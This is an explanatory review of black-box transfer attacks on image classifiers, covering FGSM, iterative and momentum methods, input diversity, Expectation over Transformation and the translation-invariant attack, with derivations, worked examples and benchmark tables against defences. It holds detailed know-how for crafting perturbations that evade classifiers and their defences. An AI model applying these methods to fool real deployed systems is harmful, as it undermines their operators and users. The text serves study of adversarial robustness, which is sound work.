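# Input diversity, translation-invariant attacks and gradient correction in the black-box transfer of adversarial examples

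## How an attack computed on one model can fool another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. A person still sees a washing machine, for example, but the model outputs another label. A pattern computed for one model often fools other models, including those with a different architecture or different training images. Researchers call this transfer, and it makes models vulnerable even to attackers who cannot see their inner workings.

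Transfer is unreliable, and since 2018 researchers have tried to improve it by randomly resizing, padding or shifting the image while computing the adversarial pattern. Each altered copy leads to somewhat different pixel changes, and a second line of work tries to filter or average out the unhelpful ones.

### The attacker's position

The attacker has one model, the surrogate, and knows its architecture and weights. The model they want to fool, whose internals they cannot see, is called the target or, in some papers, the victim. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image entirely on the surrogate and sends the target nothing until the image is finished. Other black-box attacks query the target repeatedly and use its scores or labels as feedback. White-box success means fooling the surrogate, and black-box success means fooling the target.

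In most experiments, the attacker knows more about the target than this description suggests. The surrogate and target have usually both been trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so the attacker knows what kinds of images and labels the target handles.

The perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), is the most that an attack may change any pixel value. It is usually 16, on a scale of 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change all 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image (three per pixel) at once.

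An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred readily even between large models, but that targeted examples made with existing methods rarely kept their target label on another model. Computing the attack on several surrogates at once made targeted examples transfer considerably more often.

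### Three update rules

Nearly all the attacks in this field build on three short formulas. Each uses the loss J(x, y), which measures how badly the model does on image x with true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. The gradient ∇J(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

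Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x′ is the adversarial image, and sign turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative one into −1, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full limit, ε. The reasoning comes from linear models. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If no value can move by more than ε, the score changes most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and that change equals ε·m·n. It grows with the size of the image, so many tiny changes can add up to a decisive one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same step to work.

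The iterative version, I-FGSM, comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who called it the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))}

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is a small step size, often ε/T for an attack of T steps. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. The attack computes a new gradient at every step. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen label and the plus sign with a minus, to reduce the loss for that label.

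Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients, which gives MI-FGSM:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)}

The total g starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and is usually 1, which keeps all of it. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing the gradient by this sum prevents a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

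Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, the limit on its change is 16, and the attack takes two steps, so the step size α is 8. (Ten steps of 1.6 are more usual.) After the gradient is divided by the sum of its absolute values, suppose the entry for this pixel is +5 millionths at the first step and −2 millionths at the second. Entries are this small because there are about a quarter of a million of them and their absolute values sum to one. FGSM uses only the first gradient and moves the pixel to 116 in one step. I-FGSM moves it to 108 and then back to 100. MI-FGSM adds the gradients as it goes, so its total is +5 millionths after the first step and +3 millionths after the second. Both totals are positive, so the pixel moves to 108 and then to 116.

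### Why more steps can transfer worse

A common explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes around a given image. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains transfer in terms of how networks arrange their features. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions, and attacks exploit this overlap. Two networks with the same arrangement of features, up to a rotation or reflection, have the same best attack directions. In experiments that varied the correlations between features in the data, attacks transferred 98% of the time when the correlations led both networks to similar arrangements and 5% when the features were uncorrelated.

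Real networks fall between these extremes, and a more thorough attack on one can do worse on another. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) computed attacks on Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier, and tried them on the related Inception-v4. They used a perturbation limit of 15 and 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in the study classified correctly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), compares attacks on another pair of convolutional networks, with a limit of 16, ten steps for the iterative attacks and 1,000 images.

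| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate), Xie and colleagues | Inception-v4 (target), Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 (surrogate), Wang and colleagues | VGG-16 (target), Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 99.9% | 57.9% |

In both experiments, I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time but fools the target less often than the cruder FGSM does. The success rate in the 2026 benchmark counts every image that the tested model gets wrong, including images it would have got wrong without the attack, which may raise the VGG-16 figures somewhat.

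The usual explanation is an analogy with overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate in place of the training data and transfer in place of generalisation. FGSM underfits the surrogate because it takes one large step using a gradient that is accurate only close to the original image. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can overfit by following bumps in the surrogate's loss that no other model shares. Dong and colleagues describe these bumps as "holes", exceptional regions around an image where one model errs and others do not. On Inception-v3, they found that the black-box success of I-FGSM declined gradually as they increased the number of steps from one to ten, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high.

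They attribute the advantage of momentum to steadier directions, which carry the image past the holes, and they did measure greater similarity between successive perturbations. But they also mention that momentum may improve transfer simply because steadier directions make the total perturbation larger, as with the pixel above that ended at 116 instead of returning to 100.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker than its prominence in the literature suggests. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) offered it as one possible explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* but did not test it. The gap they were explaining, between how well FGSM and iterative examples transfer, also varies with which images are counted. Among images that had already fooled their Inception-v3 surrogate, 47% of the FGSM examples and 33% of the iterative ones also fooled Inception-v4. Among all 1,000 altered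 images, the error rates were 45% and 42%. The gap reversed when Dong and colleagues used examples computed on Inception-v4 to attack Inception-v3, with I-FGSM succeeding on 35.8% of images and FGSM on 32.7%.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, propose a different cause. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as target, I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after twenty. They point out that a sign step stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, so I-FGSM keeps jumping back and forth across a maximum of the loss, whereas an ordinary gradient method would slow down near it. Attacks whose steps could only shrink relative to the gradient were steadier and more transferable in their tests. The two explanations are compatible, but instability calls for smaller steps, while overfitting calls for some change to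 the surrogate's inputs.

Attacks that run for many steps can still transfer well. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that several families of attack without momentum succeeded more often as the number of steps increased, and warned that tests at only ten steps understate their success. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the success of the targeted attack on closed commercial models improved up to 300 steps and then stopped improving.

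### How a gradient passes back through an altered image

An attacker can vary the surrogate's input by altering the image before each gradient computation. The attacker still has to change the original pixels, so they use the chain rule to obtain a gradient for the original image. They first compute the gradient at the altered image, then pass each entry back to the original pixels that produced the corresponding altered pixel, in proportion to their contribution.

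If a row of three pixels with the values 10, 20 and 30 is shifted one place to the right, the last pixel drops off and a zero fills the gap, so the model receives 0, 10, 20. If the gradient at this shifted row is 3, −1, 2, the 3 belongs to the added zero and is discarded. The −1 belongs to the first original pixel and the 2 to the second. The third pixel never reached the model, so its gradient is 0. The gradient for the original row is therefore −1, 2, 0, which is the computed gradient shifted back to the left.

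Resizing an image mixes neighbouring pixels, so it also mixes their gradients. For example, the row 10, 20, 30 can be stretched to five pixels by inserting the average of each neighbouring pair, which gives 10, 15, 20, 25, 30. Suppose the gradient at these five pixels is 1, 4, −2, 2, 3. Each inserted pixel is half one neighbour and half the other, so it passes half of its gradient to each. The first original pixel receives 1 + 2 = 3, the second 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the third 1 + 3 = 4. The second pixel's gradient is positive, although the gradient at its copy in the stretched row is negative.

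Both cases follow the same formula. A shift, a resize or a rotation computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels, plus perhaps a constant, so it has the form t(x) = Ax + b, where A is a table of weights. The gradient for the original image is then Aᵀ∇J(t(x), y), which is the gradient at the altered image multiplied by A with its rows and columns exchanged. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) start from this formula for shifts and then replace the many shifted gradients with a single smoothed one.

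### What the sign does to a small error

Gradients from altered copies of an image differ, and the sign function magnifies some of the differences. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two pixels whose gradient entries are 0.5 and 0.1. Taking the sign moves both pixels equally far, so the step points 33.7 degrees away from the gradient. In general, the cosine of this angle is ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂), where g is the gradient, n is the number of entries, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖g‖₂ is the length of g. The angle is zero only when all the entries have the same magnitude.

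If both entries have an error of −0.2, they become 0.3 and −0.1. The first pixel moves exactly as before, but the second, with ten steps of 1.6, goes down by 1.6 instead of up. Pixels with gradients near zero are the ones at risk, and for them the size of the error hardly matters once it is large enough to change the sign.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign of the gradient with a rescaled gradient and reported that this raised untargeted black-box success by 9.5% on average and by 27.5% at most. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for using the sign still holds for a single step on a linear model, but it gives less support for using the sign over many steps. Sign-based attacks nevertheless remain the standard.

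### Averaging over random transformations

A technique that predates the transfer attacks of 2018 deals with the differences by averaging. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial images that would survive printing and photography, where angle, distance and lighting vary. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), looks for an image x′ that does well on average over random transformations t:

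maximise Eₜ[log P(y* | t(x′))]

Here y* is the label the attacker wants, P is the probability the model gives it, and Eₜ is the average over t. A second term keeps the altered image close to the original when both are compared after transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws some transformations at random, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied the same identity to defences that randomly transform their input.

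EOT is a white-box technique that uses gradients from the model under attack. Athalye and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise, and Inception-v3 output the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding looks similar, but they distinguished it from EOT because they wanted to reduce overfitting to a surrogate and used a single random draw per step instead of averaging over several.

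Using few altered copies makes a sign-based update less reliable. If three copies give one pixel the gradients −0.3, +0.5 and +0.1, their mean is +0.1 and the pixel's value goes up, but an attack that drew only the first copy would lower it by a full step. Drawing more copies reduces this scatter, called gradient variance. The standard deviation of the averaged gradient falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of copies, while the computation grows in proportion to the number. Drawing more copies does not reduce bias, so if resizing pushes a pixel's gradient the same way in every copy, the average over a thousand copies is off by as much as the average over ten.

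## Random resizing and padding as an attack

Random resizing was used as a defence before it was used in attacks. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame of zeros before passing it to an image classifier. A 299 × 299 image could reach the classifier in 12,528 versions. With this defence, Inception-v3 correctly classified 97.3% of 5,000 ImageNet images that it normally classified correctly. On adversarial images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that searches for the smallest change that fools a network, the defence raised accuracy from 0% to 96.9%. In a smaller test, enlarging the images by one pixel, from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331, raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8%.

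Part of this success reflects the choice of attack. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves an image just over the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance can push it back. FGSM makes larger changes, and its images were harder to correct. At a limit of 10, the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. An attacker who knows about the defence can also prepare for it. When Xie and colleagues computed Carlini–Wagner images to fool Inception-v3 under 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once, the defence's accuracy was 62.9% on 500 images.

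In 2018 a group with many of the same members used random resizing and padding in a transfer attack. Randomly cropping, resizing or rotating training images helps keep an image classifier from overfitting them, so Xie and colleagues reasoned that similar variety might keep an attack from overfitting its surrogate. Because resizing undoes many adversarial images, they also expected resized copies to be hard cases that would lead to more transferable images. They called the method input diversity, or DI.

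### The update rule

DI changes I-FGSM in one place. At each step, the attacker computes the loss on T(xₜ; p) instead of on the current image xₜ. With probability p, T(xₜ; p) is a randomly resized and padded copy of xₜ, and otherwise it is xₜ itself:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(xₜ; p), y))}

The subscript in ∇ₓ means that the gradient is for the pixels of xₜ, not for those of the copy. The version with momentum makes the same replacement in the running total of MI-FGSM and leaves the rest of that attack unchanged:

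gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(T(xₜ; p), y) / ‖∇ₓJ(T(xₜ; p), y)‖₁

Xie and colleagues named these attacks DI²-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM, and later papers often call the second DIM. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but attacks that used resizing and padding transferred best.

The probability p sets how often the surrogate receives a transformed image. At p = 0, the two attacks become plain I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. At p = 1, the surrogate receives only transformed copies, so the attacker never computes a gradient on the untransformed image that the target will receive. Most of the 2018 experiments used p = 0.5.

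### One step in full

The published code, *attack.py*, specifies several details that the formulas leave open. When a random draw selects a transformed copy of the current 299 × 299 image, the code picks a whole number from 299 to 329 as the new side length. It then enlarges the image by nearest-neighbour resizing, which repeats existing pixels instead of blending them. For a side length of 314, for example, it repeats 15 of the rows and 15 of the columns.

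The frame is 330 × 330, which leaves 16 rows and 16 columns to fill. The code draws the number of empty rows above the image from 0 to 15. If it draws 5, the other 11 go below. It then draws the number of empty columns on the left in the same way. The code fills the border with zeros, which are mid-grey rather than black because pixel values are stored on a scale from −1 to 1.

The surrogate processes this padded copy, and the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at each of its pixels. The chain rule described earlier carries this gradient back to the original image. The entries for the grey border, about 9% of the frame, are discarded. Each remaining entry goes to the original pixel that was copied to that position, and if a pixel was copied more than once, its entries are added. Most pixels have one copy, but a pixel in a repeated row or column has two, and a pixel in both has four.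 If a pixel's two copies have gradients of +3 and −1 millionths, the original pixel receives +2 millionths, and the attack without momentum raises its value by one step. With momentum, the direction depends on the sign of the running total instead.

The random draws range from shifting the image without resizing it to enlarging it with almost no shift. A side length of 299 keeps the image at its original size and moves it by up to 30 pixels in each direction. A side length of 329 makes it 10% larger and leaves room for only one row and one column of grey padding.

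For a perturbation limit of 15, the code runs 18 steps of size 1, three more than a pixel value needs to reach the limit. Each step uses only one random draw, but momentum provides some averaging across steps. With μ = 1, the running total includes every earlier gradient in full, so the direction at the last step combines gradients from about nine transformed and nine untransformed images. This is only loosely an average over transformations, because the image changes slightly between draws.

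### Results with one surrogate

Xie and colleagues tested seven networks, all of which classified the 5,000 original images correctly, so every error in the results is due to the attack. Four of the networks had ordinary training: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the 152-layer ResNet-v2. The other three had adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial examples, in this case ones computed on other networks. Only the four standard networks served as surrogates. These are the success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

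| Tested network | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with DI | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 11.6% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens3) | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens4) | 2.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
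| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

DI and momentum each raise I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4 by a little over 20 percentage points. Together they raise it by 49 points, more than the sum of the separate gains, and the combined attack still fools the surrogate almost every time.

DI raises the success of the iterative attacks on the adversarially trained networks, but from a very low starting point. Without momentum, it does worse on all three than single-step FGSM, which reached success rates of 8.0%, 7.5% and 3.6%. The best attack in the table fools the network that is hardest to fool on 7.0% of images.

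The choice of surrogate matters about as much as the choice of attack. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM with DI fooled Inception-v3 on 78.9% of images. It fooled the adversarially trained network that was hardest to fool on 19.0%, the highest rate on that network with any single surrogate.

The benefit does not depend on sign-based steps. Xie and colleagues added DI to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss and optimisation method, and tested it on 1,000 images. The attack's success rate rose from 5.7% to 16.8% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, and from 11.4% to 33.0% when transferring from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3.

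### Results with six surrogates

To fool adversarially trained networks more often, Xie and colleagues computed the attack on six of the seven networks at once and tested it on the seventh, holding out each network in turn. They averaged the six networks' logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) and computed the loss from the average.

When the hardest adversarially trained network was held out, DI raised the success rate of MI-FGSM on it from 15.8% to 39.4% and that of I-FGSM from 8.8% to 30.4%, so DI alone did nearly twice as well as momentum alone. With momentum, DI added less on the standard networks than on the adversarially trained ones. For example, success rose from 55.6% to 70.9% on ResNet-152 and from 71.4% to 80.7% on Inception-v3. Without momentum, DI added more on the standard networks, raising success from 25.4% to 51.7% on ResNet-152 and from 43.7% to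 69.9% on Inception-v3. These figures assume a well-equipped attacker, because whenever an adversarially trained network was held out, the other two were among the surrogates.

Adding DI to MI-FGSM lowered white-box success on the combined surrogates by 4 to 7.5 percentage points in six of the seven hold-out tests. With ResNet-152 held out, for example, success fell from 96.8% to 89.3%. It stayed at about 95% when the network that was hardest to fool was held out. Xie and colleagues attributed the drop to the difficulty of fooling many networks at once, and found that smaller steps or more of them would recover some of it.

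### How often to resize

The same trade-off appeared when Xie and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 in the six-surrogate setting. As p increased, success on the held-out network rose and success on the surrogates fell, with or without momentum. Even a small p provided much of the improvement in transfer and reduced white-box success only slightly. They recommended p = 1 when the target is unlike any known network, and a moderate value when some of the targets might be networks the attacker already has.

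A newer experiment supports the advice for large images and standard surrogates. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged the results over four targets, three of them more recent architectures than any in the 2018 study. Their version of DI shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size, while the 2018 version enlarges it. Success rose steadily with p, from 43.9% at p = 0 to almost 59% at p = 1. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32, the gain peaked at 3.9 points at p = 0.4 and fell to 0.5 points at p = 1, so transforming every image is not always best. With surrogates trained on adversarial examples, raising p made transfer worse.

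Xie and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 15 to 31, at p = 0.5. Success on the held-out networks kept rising with more steps, both with and without momentum, except that the attack with momentum did not improve on adversarially trained networks. In Dong and colleagues' earlier experiment, transfer with plain I-FGSM declined as the number of steps increased from one to ten. The two experiments used different surrogates and step ranges, but the contrast is what one would expect if DI reduces overfitting.

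### The test against competition defences

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports on a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference. Contestants submitted 91 untargeted attacks and 107 defences, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 images that had never appeared in a public dataset. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the perturbation limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. MI-FGSM, computed on eight networks at once, won the untargeted attack track. The 2017 resizing defence came second among the defences, behind a network trained to remove adversarial noise.

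After the contest, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the three best defences and added three of the organisers' baseline networks. They drew the perturbation limits as in the contest and attacked all six with the winning entry's settings, with and without DI at p = 0.4:

| Defence or baseline network | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (1st place) | 14.9% | 20.0% | +5.1 |
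| Random resizing and padding (2nd place) | 45.7% | 69.8% | +24.1 |
| JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming (3rd place) | 46.6% | 64.4% | +17.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.3% | 93.3% | −4.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.4% | 92.4% | −3.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.7% | 97.9% | −0.8 |
| Average | 66.4% | 73.0% | +6.6 |

The average combines white-box success against the three baseline networks, which were all among the eight surrogates, with success against the three actual defences. White-box success was already close to its ceiling and fell slightly with DI. Average success against the defences was much lower, but it rose from 35.7% to 51.4%, a much larger gain than the overall average shows.

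The largest gain is against the defence that itself resizes and pads images. According to Kurakin and colleagues, this defence enlarged images to between 310 and 330 pixels, padded them to 331 and averaged its predictions over 30 random versions. DI uses nearly the same operation to compute its adversarial images. The defence's classifier was the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which was also one of the attacker's surrogates. The attacker therefore lacked only the random layers, so the table gives a rough measure of the protection they added. They cut the success rate of MI-FGSM from 95.4% on the bare network to 45.7%, or by about half, and that of MI-FGSM with DI from 92.4% to 69.8%, or by about a quarter.

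An attack thus seems to gain most when its transformation matches the defence's, but the match need not be exact. The third-placed defence compressed, rotated, shifted and zoomed its images, and DI still gained 17.8 points against it, perhaps because shifting and zooming resemble padding and resizing. DI gained few points against the denoiser, which does nothing similar. In relative terms, though, the success rate against the denoiser grew by 34%, close to the 38% for the third-placed defence. Three defences are also too few to isolate the effect of matching, since they differ in many other ways.

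Later results make the denoiser look less unusual. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and a fixed perturbation limit of 16, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised success against the same denoising method from 17.9% to 42.0%. That gain is as large as the one against random resizing in 2018, even though the denoiser uses no transformation matching DI's that could explain it. Success against an adversarially trained network rose only from 40.6% to 41.4%. The average over all 13 models and defences, including the surrogate, rose from 38.3% to 49.6%.

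Transfer attacks used random transformations before DI. The runner-up in the competition's untargeted track, by Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile Communications, applied small random projective transformations, which include rotation, scaling and tilting. It averaged the gradients over a few draws at each step, much as Expectation over Transformation does. Kurakin and colleagues give its average success rate against all the defences as 77.7%, compared with 78.2% for the winner. Its lowest success rate against any single defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner. The two entries also used different surrogates, so the transformations may not account for the difference. Huang left the transformations out of the targeted attack because they sharply reduced success even on the surrogates, which misclassified the altered images but seldom gave them the target label.

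### Why resizing might help

Xie and colleagues' first explanation is that DI works like data augmentation and reduces overfitting. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent, and includes the trade-off between white-box and black-box success and the benefit from extra steps. In *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) tested it more directly by generating 1,000 adversarial images on Inception-v3 with each of three methods: I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI with momentum. They then rotated, shifted or rescaled the images and recorded Inception-v3's loss on them. Before these changes, the I-FGSM images had the highest loss and the DI images the lowest. Afterward, the I-FGSM images lost much of their effect, while the loss on the DI images changed slowly.

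DI therefore appears to fit the surrogate less closely, and its results appear to depend less on the exact position and size of the image. Success rates on a single surrogate do not show this, because an image counts as a success whether the network is slightly or badly wrong. The measurement was made only on the surrogate, so it does not establish that lower sensitivity to position and size explains why the images transfer.

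Xie and colleagues' second explanation builds on the common idea that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries. An image that stays adversarial under small transformations would lie in a region beyond the surrogate's boundary rather than at an isolated point, and that region is more likely to overlap with the corresponding region of another network. They presented this as a hypothesis and left testing it to future work.

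The idea that adversarial examples transfer because models have similar decision boundaries is older than DI and has known problems. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses one of them, which is that transfer is not symmetrical even though similarity is. In the 2018 results, for example, MI-FGSM with DI succeeded on 78.9% of images from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, but on only 47.9% in the other direction. Shared boundaries may still be part of the cause, since some surrogates may be better than others at revealing them.

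Researchers have since proposed other mechanisms without settling on one. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) keeps the assumption of similar boundaries but adds that networks can give the same label while relying on different parts of an object. In one photograph of a snake, ResNet-18 relied on the belly, and Swin, a transformer, on the head and tail. On this view, transformations help if they spread the perturbation over all the parts that a network might use. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that perturbations transfer better when their effect depends less on their regions working together. It lists DI among the methods designed by intuition, but DI is not one of the twelve that its proofs cover.

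DI's small gains on defended models may also be partly because these models rely on different image regions from standard ones. In their 2019 paper on translation-invariant attacks, Dong and colleagues mapped the regions that contributed most to each network's prediction. The maps of three standard networks resembled one another, while those of four defended models differed from them. A perturbation fitted to the regions a standard surrogate uses may therefore miss the ones that matter to a defended target, even if it survives a change of size or position.

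## The translation-invariant attack

Dong and colleagues designed the translation-invariant attack (TI) in 2019 for use against defended models. They optimized a single perturbation over many shifted copies of the image so that it would depend less on the regions the surrogate uses. As a shortcut, they replaced the shifting with a blur applied to a single gradient.

### From many gradients to one

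The attack looks for an image x′, within the usual perturbation limit, that does well on a weighted sum over shifts:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j pixels along the other, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that shifted copy. Both i and j run from −k to k. DI draws one random copy per step, while this sum includes every shift in the range. There are (2k+1)² shifts, so for k = 7 the attacker would need 225 gradients at each step.

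The shortcut takes four lines. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss at the pixels of an image z.

(1) ∇ₓ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ∇ₓJ(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

(2) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ( g(Tᵢⱼ(x)) )

(3) ≈ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ( g(x) )

(4) = W ∗ g(x)

Line 1 holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Line 2 applies the chain rule to the shift, so the attacker computes the gradient at the shifted copy and moves it back by the same distance. Both steps are exact, but the attacker still needs a separate gradient for every copy.

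Line 3 replaces the gradient at each shifted copy with the gradient at the unshifted image. This assumes that a shifted image has nearly the same gradient, and it is the only approximation in the derivation. All the terms now contain the same array, g(x), shifted by different amounts. Line 4 rewrites their weighted sum as a convolution, which replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted sum of the entries around it. The kernel W is a square table of these weights with 2k+1 entries on each side.

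The attacker can put the smoothed gradient into any of the earlier update rules. In the single-step attack, for example, it gives:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x, y))

In TI-DIM, Dong and colleagues' name for the combination with DI and momentum, the attacker smooths each DI gradient before adding it to the running total. Smoothing takes far less computation than calculating a gradient.

Smoothing with the kernel can reverse the sign of a pixel's gradient. Suppose three adjacent pixels in a row have gradients of +4, −1 and +4, and the kernel weights are 1/4 for a shift of one pixel to the left, 1/2 for no shift and 1/4 for a shift of one pixel to the right. Under the assumption in line 3, the gradient values stay in place when the image shifts. The middle pixel therefore lines up with the −1 when the image is not shifted, with the right-hand +4 when it shifts right, and with the left-hand +4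 when it shifts left. Its smoothed gradient is the weighted sum 1/4 × 4 + 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 4 = +1.5, so TI raises the pixel by a full step, whereas a plain sign-based attack would lower it by the same amount.

### What the shortcut assumes

Dong and colleagues justify line 3 by noting that convolutional networks tend to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image. They acknowledge that real networks have this property only approximately, so they tested it for small shifts. They moved 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and averaged the losses of four ordinary networks over the images at each position. The averages changed smoothly, so they concluded that a network treats an image and a slightly shifted copy as almost the same input.

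This test measured losses, but line 3 is about gradients, which can vary widely even when the loss barely changes. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000x) never moves more than 0.01 from zero, but its slope swings between −10 and +10. Averaging over 1,000 images can also hide large changes on individual ones. The test also used unaltered images, whereas an iterative attack needs gradients at images it has already partly perturbed. A direct test would compare the directions of the gradients at an image and at its shifted copies.

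Even perfect translation invariance would not justify line 3. If shifting an image never changed the loss, the gradient would move with the image. In the example, the middle pixel would keep its gradient of −1 in every shifted copy, so the average would still be −1. Ignoring the image's edges, every term in line 2 would equal the original gradient, so averaging would change nothing and blurring the gradient would give the wrong result. Line 3 is valid only if the gradient stays in place while the image moves. The gradient can meet both conditions only if neighbouring pixels already have similar gradients, in which case the kernel has little to smooth. The loss can therefore stay flat under shifts even for a network where the shortcut fails.

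Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, later showed that the distance between the exact average gradient and the approximate one is at most c₁ · c₂, where c₁ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the image changes and c₂ limits the average distance between the image and its transformed copies. This bound is useful only if c₁ is small, which is in question. They concede that networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, do not strictly meet the smoothness condition that c₁ describes, but they cite theoretical work showing that very large networks come close to it.

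These points make the success of TI weak evidence for the argument that led to it, though the blur can still be a good attack. The tested networks were also all convolutional, and vision transformers can be more sensitive to shifts.

### Three kernels

Dong and colleagues compared three sets of weights, with i and j running from −k to k in each. The attacker divides the linear and Gaussian weights by the sum of their own set so that each set adds up to one.

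- Uniform: every weight is 1/(2k+1)².
- Linear: the weight is proportional to (1 − |i|/(k+1)) · (1 − |j|/(k+1)).
- Gaussian: the weight is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)), where σ is the width.

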